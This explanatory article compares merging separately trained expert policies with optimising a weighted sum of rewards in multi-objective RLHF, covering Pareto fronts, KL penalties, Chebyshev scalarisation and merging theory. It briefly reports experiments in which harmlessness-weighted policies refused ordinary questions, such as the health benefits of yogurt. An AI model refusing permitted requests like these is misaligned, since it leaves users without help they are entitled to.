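# Merging separately trained policies or optimising one combined reward: two ways to cover the range of human preferences

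## Several rewards and the policies that trade them off

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. People want answers to be helpful, harmless and perhaps short, and these aims conflict often enough that two reasonable users can want different balances between them. A developer can add the measures of these qualities into one reward and train a model to maximise it, either once or again for each balance users want. Or the developer can train a separate model for each quality and merge the models afterwards in whatever proportions a user asks for. The two methods differ in the resources they need, how much of the range of preferences they cover, and how well anyone can predict what a chosen balance will produce.

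### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy is a trained model viewed as a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over answers. The standard way to fit a policy to human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preference data and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and update the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

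The preference data are mostly comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model turns many such picks into a score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and picks is a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, and which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives as

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

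If two answers have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted win rates match the ones in the data. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. A single score per answer cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to look beyond RLHF.

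The last step maximises the expected score minus a charge:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each answer that $\pi$ produces, take the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; the divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio. If the new policy makes its typical answers ten times as likely as the reference did, the divergence is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.2$, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), the penalty is then almost half a point of reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same procedure for diffusion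 models, describes two forces, one towards preferred outputs and one back towards the reference. The second force matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores become less meaningful as answers move further from the kind that annotators compared.

### Two objectives and a weighting

An objective is one quality that answers are scored on, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and each has its own reward model. Lee and colleagues asked a policy "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" under three different weightings of these two objectives. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy listed deer, ducks, turkeys, elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

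(Hunting deer is legal in many places, and plenty of people would see no harm in the list. But harmlessness in this experiment means a high score from one particular reward model, a version of GPT-2 trained on the harmlessness part of a public set of comparisons. The same caution applies to every objective in this literature.)

With several reward models, each answer gets a list of scores, a reward vector $(r_1, \dots, r_M)$. A weighting is a list of shares $(w_1, \dots, w_M)$ that add to one and state how much each objective counts. Multiplying and adding gives the scalarised reward:

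$$r_w = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_M r_M.$$

This is a single number again, so the RLHF machinery applies to it unchanged.

Weighting two rewards equally gives them equal importance only if they share a scale. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the helpfulness reward is a preference score, while the humour reward is the raw output of a classifier that separates humorous text from the rest, so a point of one isn't necessarily worth a point of the other. The reward that varies more from answer to answer has more influence on the sum than its weight suggests.

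### Dominance, the Pareto front and its measures

Suppose a developer has four policies with the following average scores. (The numbers are invented. The last three columns hold the scalarised reward, with the share of helpfulness first.)

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 80/20 | 50/50 | 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
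| D | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. B dominates D, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to use D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since each scores higher on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C. Moving along the front to gain on one objective always means losing on another.

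A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every weighting. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it this way to drop redundant policies without making any user worse off. In the table, policy A is best when helpfulness gets more than two thirds of the weight, C is best when it gets less than one third, and B is best in between, so the coverage set needs all three. A coverage set can be smaller than the Pareto front because some policies on a front are not best under any weighting. The next section discusses this difference.

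Papers usually compare whole fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region a front dominates, measured from a poor reference point. Measured from (0, 0), A, B and C together dominate an area of 11, which falls to 7 without B.

Papers define hypervolume differently, so a higher value is not always better. Lee and colleagues measure the dominated region, so higher is better. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, and 0.340 is a better score than 0.367. Values from different papers can't be compared in any case, because they depend on the reference point. Lee and colleagues set their reference point just below the worst scores among all the methods they compare, so adding one very bad method can raise every method's hypervolume.

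In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) raise the more fundamental objection that hypervolume does not correspond to anything a user receives. Adding a policy at the far end of a front can raise hypervolume a lot even if hardly anyone wants that policy, while adding a useful policy close to existing ones barely changes it.

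### What a developer can build

The simplest plan is to pick one weighting, such as half and half, and train one policy on the corresponding scalarised reward. If training goes well, the result is something like policy B, and every user gets it, including those who would have preferred A or C.

A developer who wants to serve other balances can repeat the run for each point on a grid of weightings. Papers call this per-weighting training MORLHF or just MORL. Lee and colleagues use eleven weightings for two objectives, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of ten, and so need eleven training runs and eleven stored models. With the same steps, three objectives have 66 possible weightings and four have 286. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but it is risky because, as Rame and colleagues warn, a small change in preference can change the best policy a great deal. Because per-weighting training optimises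 a policy directly for each weighting on the grid, Lee and colleagues treat it as the ideal for methods that use less compute to match.

Training once on a fixed weighting and training separately for each of several weightings are both called training on a "single reward", which causes much confusion. One run on a fixed weighting takes about as little compute as reward training can and covers one point of the front, while eleven runs take eleven times the compute and cover eleven points. Someone who argues that merging beats a single combined reward may mean that it gives users a choice that a fixed weighting doesn't, which is close to trivially true. Or they may be making the much stronger claim, which needs evidence, that merged policies are as good as policies trained for each weighting.

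Merging starts from experts, policies that each train on one objective. In the running case the developer makes two runs from the same starting model, one on the helpfulness reward and one on the harmlessness reward. When a user asks for 70% helpfulness, parameter merging takes the parameters of the two experts (the numbers inside the networks) and averages them position by position:

$$\theta = 0.7\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + 0.3\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

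The result is one network of ordinary size, and merging requires no further training. Rame and colleagues named the method rewarded soups. The coefficients can equal the user's weighting, or they can be chosen by scoring several merges on a validation set and keeping the one that suits the user best. A related method, logit mixing, keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions of each next token, so every token takes one pass through each expert.

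Nobody has trained the merged policy at 70/30. A formula produces the trade-offs between the experts, and the main dispute is whether those trade-offs are optimal. Rame and colleagues call their optimality a "working hypothesis", which they test by experiment and prove approximately in a simplified setting.

A newer alternative is the conditioned policy, a single model that takes the weighting as part of its input and trains on many weightings in one run. Lee and colleagues, for example, write "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of the prompt.

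### Choosing before training or after it

The comparison predates chatbots and comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a field whose examples include reservoirs, wind farms and traffic. By 2011, researchers in the field were dividing their algorithms into single-policy methods, which return one policy for one known preference, and multi-policy methods, which return a set of policies to choose from.

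According to Roijers and colleagues, whether to compute one policy or a set depends on when the weighting is known. Their example is a transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. If planning is slow, the operator does better to compute a set of policies once and pick from it each day at the current price. In a variant, a faster system needs a train line that would spoil a beautiful view. No one can quantify the view's value, but a committee can still compare the finished options and choose one. If the weighting is known in advance and doesn't change, and the preference is a weighted sum, one policy is enough. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024) calls the two approaches "first-decide-then-optimize" and "first-optimize-then-decide".

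The case for choosing the weights after training rests on a finding from decision analysis, cited by Roijers and colleagues, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues add that whoever sets the weights before training is guessing at their effect, and that this person is usually an engineer making a decision that belongs to somebody else. They also describe a study that used a single hand-made reward to train a controller to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, with acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of its controllers were better than the original. This is a fair argument for trying more than one weighting, but not for preferring merging to a grid of separate runs.

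In the older vocabulary, the grid is itself a multi-policy method. Hayes and colleagues class it as an "outer loop", which reruns a single-policy algorithm with different settings. Rame and colleagues brought the multi-policy idea to foundation models, the large pre-trained networks behind chatbots and image generators, arguing that one model cannot suit everyone. An outer loop would require training and storing many of these large models, so they proposed merging as an affordable way to let users choose after training.

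### Cost, coverage and interpretability

Every method requires training, storage, computation for each generated token, and evaluation, and a method can need little of one and a lot of another. Training is measured in runs and GPU hours, and storage in the number of models, or sets of added parameters, that a developer has to keep. People tend to overlook evaluation. Hayes and colleagues recommend a separate and thorough evaluation of every policy in a set before anyone selects from it, since estimates from training can be noisy or biased. A developer can do this for eleven trained policies, but merging can produce a new policy for every weighting a user enters, which leaves no fixed set to evaluate.

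Coverage is how close the best available policy comes to the optimum for every weighting, including the worst-served one. For a given weighting, the shortfall is the highest scalarised reward any policy could reach minus the reward the method delivers. Hayes and colleagues call the largest shortfall across all weightings the maximal utility loss. If the developer in the table offers only A and C, a user at 50/50 gets 2.5 where 3 was possible, and this loss of 0.5 is the largest for any weighting. How serious the missing policy looks depends on the measure, since the loss averaged over all weightings is only about 0.08, while hypervolume drops by more than a third.

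This yardstick requires the true optimum, which no one knows for a large language model, so researchers substitute the best result from any method in the comparison. If every method misses a region, the measured loss there is zero. Some papers also report a simpler figure, such as the "minimum scalarised return" of Lee and colleagues, which is the lowest scalarised reward over the grid, with no comparison to the best achievable reward. A developer who offers A, B and C has no loss anywhere in the table above, but the scalarised reward still falls from 4 at the extremes to 3 in the middle.

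Interpretability here means that a person who sets a weighting can tell what will result from it, and has little to do with the inner workings of a network. Part of the argument for separate objectives is that they help explain a decision after the fact. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase. With one overall reward, the robot's designers can learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, they can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection for language models in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, arguing that a scalar reward alone cannot show whether safety came at the expense of usefulness or the reverse.

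The objection is sound, but it applies more to what developers report than to how they train. Anyone can score a policy trained on a scalarised reward with each reward model separately and publish all the scores. So keeping the rewards separate does not by itself make merging better by this standard.

The methods can differ in how well the weight on an objective predicts the result. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling an objective's weight does not in general double the result, so the relation has to be measured. One test is to raise the weight on harmlessness in even steps and record whether the harmlessness score rises at each step, and how evenly. Another is to show people a weighting and two answers, ask which answer the weighting produced, and count how often they are right.

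## Theory: what a weighted sum of rewards can reach

Training a separate policy for each weighting of the rewards is a good benchmark for methods that need less compute only if the policy that maximises the weighted sum is worth having and varying the weights produces every trade-off somebody might want. A short proof shows that the maximiser always lies on the Pareto front. Whether weighted sums can reach the whole front depends on whether a policy may randomise, and papers on language models often state the answer too broadly.

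### Why no policy dominates the maximiser

Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$, taken over prompts and sampled answers. Suppose $\pi$ maximises $w_1 J_1 + \dots + w_M J_M$ with every share positive, and suppose some other policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Then

$$\sum_i w_i \big(J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)\big) > 0,$$

because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. So $\pi'$ has the higher scalarised reward, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ had the highest. Nothing in the argument depends on what kind of policies are on offer. It holds for all conceivable policies and equally for the ones that a particular network can represent.

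The proof fails if an objective's share of the weight is zero, because $\pi'$ may do better only on that objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two actions both score 0.8 on the first objective but score 0.2 and 0.7 on the second. With all the weight on the first objective, the two actions tie and an optimiser may return either. The result is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is strictly better on every objective. This matters for merging because each expert is usually trained with all the weight on one objective. A helpfulness expert can end up less harmless than it could have been at the same level of helpfulness. In theory, giving harmlessness even a tiny share of the weight would prevent this.

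### Three answers to one prompt

The converse question is whether every point on the front is the best one for some weighting. Points that are best for some weighting are called supported, and the rest unsupported. For example, suppose a single prompt has three possible answers, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. A is a full answer and scores (1, 0), B is a refusal and scores (0, 1), and C is a partial answer with cautions and scores (0.4, 0.4). The scores are invented, and the letters stand for answers, not for the policies in the earlier table.

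None of the three dominates another. But if helpfulness has share $w$, the scalarised rewards are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.4 for C. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so no weighting selects C. In a plot of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and maximising a weighted sum never selects a point below the line between two other available points. The middle policy in the earlier table, at (3, 3), was supported because it lay above the line between (4, 1) and (1, 4). At (2.4, 2.4) it would still have been undominated, but no weighting would have selected it.

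Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position. The owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with a different mineral, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But that site isn't the most valuable choice at any pair of prices, so the owner isn't maximising a weighted sum.

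A fourth option is to toss a coin and give A on heads and B on tails. This averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C, but it never produces a balanced answer. Half the people who ask get the full answer with no cautions, and the other half get a refusal.

### Do linear sums miss part of the front?

The example seems to prove a common claim in this literature, that weighted sums cannot find trade-offs where the front bends inwards. (Papers call such stretches "concave" or "non-convex", depending partly on whether they maximise or minimise their objectives.) *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) calls the limitation well known and gives a geometrical argument for it. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) extends the criticism to reinforcement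 learning, using three test problems whose true fronts are known. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the limitation as one reason against fixed weightings when training agents to be accurate and to use tools sparingly.

A language model, however, is a probability distribution over answers, and most of these papers judge it by its average rewards. That changes the geometry. Given any two policies, a developer can toss a biased coin before each answer and use the first policy with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The average rewards of the combination are

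$$p\,J(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,J(\pi_2),$$

which is a point on the straight line between the two. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex. The front of a convex set has no inward bends. In the example, C hasn't gone missing from the front. Once mixtures are allowed C is no longer on it, because the coin-flip dominates it.

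Qiu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when there are finitely many states and actions, the attainable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) also places the front on the boundary of such a shape. Through any undominated point, one can draw a line (or, with more objectives, a plane) that has the whole shape on one side, and the tilt of that line gives a weighting for which the point is optimal. Qiu and colleagues show that a stochastic policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum whose weights are all positive. They also show that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies when only deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt, are considered.

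So the common claim is not true in general for stochastic policies judged by their average rewards, which is the setting Li and colleagues use. It holds only under a further condition.

One such condition is a limit on the available policies. A network may be able to represent two policies but not their mixture, and Lee and colleagues call closure under mixing "an idealization for any single parameterization". Always taking the most likely next token also limits the policies, because it makes the model deterministic. But a developer can restore the missing mixtures by keeping both models and flipping a coin to choose which one responds. Even a deterministic policy can give A on half of its prompts and B on the other half, so its average rewards over a large and varied set of prompts can come close to those of the coin flip.

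The condition that matters more for users is that single answers count. Suppose a user values an answer by its lower score, so that a refusal and a reckless answer are both worthless to them. Applying this standard to average rewards gives the coin-flip 0.5 and C 0.4. Applying it to each answer and then averaging gives the coin-flip 0, because every answer it produces scores zero on one of the rewards, while C still gets 0.4. *gTLO* (2022), which proposes a non-linear method, calls the first calculation scalarised expected return and the second expected scalarised return. The two give the same result for a weighted sum but generally differ for other ways of combining rewards.

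Which of them applies depends on who receives the answers. Someone who asks one medical question gets one answer, so the average over other people's answers doesn't help them. An operator with a million conversations a day may care about averages, and in that case a non-linear preference does little harm to the weighted-sum approach. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy for any strictly increasing preference over average results is still Pareto-optimal, and that with $K$ objectives a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies achieves it. The operator can find A and B with weighted sums and then mix them. The mine owner could similarly alternate between the two rich sites, which would give the clients more of both minerals than the mixed site does.

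Roijers and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their taxonomy. When the goal is to find a set of policies to choose from later, they recommend targeting the full Pareto front only if preferences may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic. If preferences are linear, or if mixtures are acceptable, the supported policies are enough.

### Ties and jumps

A weighted sum can make a mixture of behaviours optimal without singling it out. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two have the same scalarised reward of 0.5, so the coin-flip is optimal, but so is always refusing. At 51/49 the only optimum is to give A every time, and at 49/51 it is to give B every time, so moving the weighting from one end to the other produces an abrupt switch between two behaviours.

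The same thing happens with any polytope, because its front consists of flat pieces and a single weighting gives all the points on each piece the same score. Qiu and colleagues use nearly the same case, with actions at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), to argue that weighted sums give users poor control even where they cover everything. The weighted sum has no fault in coverage here, since no user loses any scalarised reward at any weighting, but a user who wants a blend has no way to request it.

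### Judging by the worst objective, or by a threshold

Chebyshev scalarisation addresses both the missed points and the ties. For each objective it takes the shortfall from the best average that any policy achieves on that objective, $J_i^*$, multiplies it by the objective's share, and makes the largest of these products as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i\big(J_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

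(Qiu and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each shortfall.) In the example, the best attainable score is 1 on both objectives. With equal shares, A and B each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5. C falls short by 0.6 on each objective, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, and a developer choosing a single answer by this rule chooses C. The rule picks C as long as the share of helpfulness is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

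If mixtures are allowed and the rule applies to averages, the coin-flip beats C with a value of 0.25. The best mixture then follows the shares across their whole range, giving A 70% of the time at 70/30 and 60% of the time at 60/40. Qiu and colleagues prove that this kind of scalarisation can find every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or not, and recommend it for that reason. Its drawbacks are that the developer has to know or estimate each $J_i^*$, that the maximum makes the objective harder to optimise than a sum, and that a solution that isn't unique may be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

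In a constraint method, the developer chooses one objective to maximise and sets a minimum for each of the others, instead of weighting them all. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops such a method for language models, with adjustable thresholds, and shows that the result is Pareto-optimal if the thresholds are suitably chosen. In the example, suppose the developer maximises helpfulness and requires harmlessness of at least 0.4. Among single answers, B and C qualify, and C is more helpful. If only the average has to meet the threshold, the best policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.6 and an average harmlessness of 0.4.

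| Rule | Choosing one answer | Choosing a mixture by its averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal shares | A or B (tie) | Any mixture of A and B (tie) |
| Chebyshev, equal shares | C | A 50%, B 50% |
| Most helpful with harmlessness at least 0.4 | C | A 60%, B 40% |

The right-hand column shows that neither alternative guarantees balanced answers. Chebyshev scalarisation and constraints find C only if the developer applies them to each answer separately. This is fairly easy for language models, because a reward model normally scores an answer once, when it is complete. The developer can apply the non-linear rule to that one reward vector and train on the resulting number as usual. Roijers and colleagues warn that a non-linear rule breaks the usual reinforcement learning methods when rewards build up over many steps, because applying the rule to the total reward no longer gives the same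 result as applying it to each step's reward and adding the results.

On a convex set, the policy that is best under a constraint on averages also maximises some weighted sum, here the one with equal shares, and the threshold determines which of the tied policies is chosen. The practical difference is that with a constraint, the developer specifies a threshold for the result, and anyone can score answers afterwards to check whether it was met. The threshold can also be impossible to meet, and the developer may not discover this until training has failed.

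### What the KL penalty changes

Real training subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and this changes the answer to the question about C. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r_w(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r_w(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever number $Z$ makes the results add to one:

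$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_w(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Solving this for $r_w(y)$ gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Put that into the first expression, and the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

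Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the shares are equal. The scalarised rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the exponentials are $e^1$, $e^1$ and $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.718, 2.718 and 2.226. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.355, 0.355 and 0.290. C, which no weighting could select, now appears 29% of the time. It appears 23% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 6% when $\beta$ is 0.05, and its probability approaches zero as $\beta$ does.

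The reference policy can matter more than the rewards. If it gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy still gives C 77% of the time. A model that already tends to give partial answers with cautions will mostly keep giving them under a moderate penalty, even if those answers are unsupported points.

In exchange, the policy gives up some reward. The optimum with the uniform reference averages about (0.47, 0.47), which the plain coin-flip dominates. Lee and colleagues count this loss, which shrinks with $\beta$, as one source of the gap between a trained policy and the best attainable one. The proof at the start of the section still applies if closeness to the reference is treated as another objective with weight $\beta$, so no other policy does at least as well as the optimum on every reward and on closeness, and strictly better on one of them.

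The penalty also removes the ties, because the optimum is unique and changes smoothly with the weighting. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to get more reward makes that change more abrupt. With the uniform reference and $\beta = 0.5$, raising the weight on helpfulness from 50% to 60% and then to 70% raises the probability of A from 0.35 to 0.43 and then to 0.50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same steps raise it from 0.42 to 0.79 and then to 0.94.

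### Even weightings, uneven results

Even on a smoothly curved front without flat pieces, equal steps in the weighting need not produce equal steps in behaviour. Das and Dennis trace this to the slope of the front. At the best point for a given weighting, gaining one more unit of helpfulness means losing an amount of harmlessness equal to the weight on helpfulness divided by the weight on harmlessness. The weighting therefore sets the rate at which one objective is traded for the other, and the shape of the front determines how much of each the user gets.

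Suppose the front follows the curve harmlessness $= 1 - \text{helpfulness}^2$, with both between 0 and 1. For share $w$ of helpfulness, calculus puts the best helpfulness score at $w / (2(1-w))$, up to the maximum of 1. Going through the weightings in steps of ten gives:

| Share of helpfulness | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
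| Harmlessness | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

The last four of the eleven weightings produce the same policy, so three of the training runs are wasted. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 50% to 70%, harmlessness falls from 0.75 to zero. To get helpfulness scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a developer would need weights of about 0%, 33%, 50%, 60% and 67%, and could calculate these only if they already knew the curve. Evenly spaced weights are therefore a poor way to sample a front, and a user can predict little about a policy from the label "70% helpful" alone.

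### The scale of the rewards

The exchange rate also depends on the scale of each reward model's scores, which nobody chose. If the helpfulness model's scores were ten times as large and nothing else changed, a 50/50 weighting would have the effect of a 91/9 weighting on the original scores. Under a KL penalty, the total weight on the rewards would also grow by a factor of 5.5, which works like cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to about 0.09. The developer would get a policy that favours helpfulness more and moves further from the reference than intended.

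Stretching a reward in this way changes the weighting at which each supported policy appears, but not which policies are on the front or which of them are supported. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

Reward models trained on comparisons may well have mismatched scales, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns agreement among annotators into distance between scores. When nearly everyone picks the same answer from a pair, the two scores end up far apart. An objective that is easy to judge can therefore have widely spread scores even if it isn't important, while pooling labels from people who disagree pulls scores together.

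One remedy is to rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1, which requires knowing its range. Another is to replace each score with its rank among the answers sampled in the same batch. Lee and colleagues use a smoothed rank to choose which weightings to train on, and found that rescaling by the range gave nearly the same fronts. Unlike rescaling by the range, however, ranking can change which answers are supported. Among A, B and C, ranking each objective from 0 to 1 moves C from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), which is on the line between A and B, so all three tie with equal weights.

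Chebyshev scalarisation is as sensitive to stretched rewards as a weighted sum. A constraint is less sensitive because the developer can stretch its threshold along with the score, but someone still has to decide what a harmlessness score of 0.4 means.

### What optimality results leave open

These results describe the optimum, which a training run may not reach. Suppose the prompt had a fourth possible answer that scored (0.9, 0.9), and the starting model produced it once in a million samples. Without a KL penalty, the best policy at equal shares gives that answer every time. A run that samples a hundred thousand answers from the starting model has about a 90% chance of never producing it.

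In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They compared nine ways of combining these objectives, including weighted sums and a form of Chebyshev scalarisation. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak; the ninth failed to learn. When they used the same procedure on a newer model of similar size, most methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum sacrificed accuracy for the other objectives.

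Lu and Jiang use a covariance to explain whether a small training step improves or worsens an objective. The objective improves if, among the answers the model currently gives, those with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective, and it gets worse if they tend to score badly. The covariance can change sign as the model changes, so an objective can rise early in a run and fall later even though the weights stay fixed. Lu and Jiang also argue that training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially when the model initially gives the best answer a low probability.

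The optimum of a weighted sum can give up some accuracy for brevity, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a run missed its optimum. When Lu and Jiang raised the weight on lagging objectives during training, final accuracy on the first model rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but the new weights also changed the trade-off they were optimising for. We can't tell a bad optimum from a failure to reach a good one without knowing where the front lies, and the theorems don't locate it for a real model.

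They also take the reward models as given. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on one public dataset, with most of the weight on harmlessness, refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training scored such refusals highly, but another harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. A policy that is exactly Pareto-optimal by the first model's scores can therefore be dominated by the second's.

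## Theory: when merging separately trained policies gives the right policy

Parameter merging averages the experts' parameters without directly optimising the scalarised reward. Under some conditions, this average is still the best policy for the user's weighting of the rewards. Most of the theory concerns what happens when those conditions fail.

### Two working hypotheses

Write $\theta_i$ for the parameters of expert $i$, and $J_k(\theta)$ for the average score on objective $k$ of the policy with parameters $\theta$. The merging coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add to one. Rame and colleagues call their first hypothesis linear mode connectivity:

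$$J_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i J_k(\theta_i) \quad \text{for every objective } k.$$

The right-hand side is what users would get on average if the developer picked an expert at random for each answer, with probability $\lambda_i$ for expert $i$. Under the hypothesis, a merged policy does at least as well as this random choice. That is a low standard for a policy, since choosing at random can fall far short of the front. But it is surprising that merged networks would meet it, because averaging two networks parameter by parameter could easily produce gibberish.

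The other hypothesis is that the merged policies cover the Pareto front. For every policy $\theta^*$ that no other policy dominates, some choice of coefficients gives

$$J_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) = J_k(\theta^*) \quad \text{for every objective } k.$$

If the hypothesis holds, then for every weighting of the rewards, some merged policy maximises the scalarised reward, but its merging coefficients need not equal the user's weights. Rame and colleagues compare merges only with policies that the same training procedure can reach, so a better algorithm or better data could produce a policy that beats every merge without refuting the hypothesis.

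### Why the experts need a common start

Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. Take a toy network with two parameters $u$ and $v$ that multiplies its input by $uv$. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) behave identically, but their average is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. Large networks have a vast number of equivalent settings. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Two networks trained from scratch generally reach different settings, and Rame and colleagues cite earlier work showing that linear mode connectivity then fails.

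Experts trained from the same model start in the same version, and a short training run keeps them close to it. Suppose the toy network starts at (1, 1) and training moves one expert to (1.1, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2). The experts multiply their input by 1.1 and 1.2, so averaging their outputs multiplies it by 1.15. The merged network, at (1.05, 1.1), multiplies it by 1.155. If both experts move twice as far, the multipliers are 1.3 for the averaged outputs and 1.32 for the merged network, so the gap grows from 0.005 to 0.02.

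Rame and colleagues prove the general version: averaging parameters approximates averaging outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts. The outputs can be logits, the raw scores that a language model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Merging parameters therefore approximates mixing logits and takes less compute. Longer training could move the experts further apart and make the approximation worse, but merging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the length of their runs on two tasks.

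### Rewards that curve alike

To ask whether a merge is optimal, Rame and colleagues treat each objective as a quadratic function of the parameters. Any smooth function looks quadratic close to its peak, so this is reasonable if the experts stay near one another. In the simplest case, each objective falls off equally fast in every direction from its own expert:

$$J_i(\theta) = J_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \,\|\theta - \theta_i\|^2.$$

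Here $\eta_i$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the score drops as the parameters leave the peak. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives the best policy for shares $w_i$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i \eta_i \theta_i}{\sum_i w_i \eta_i}.$$

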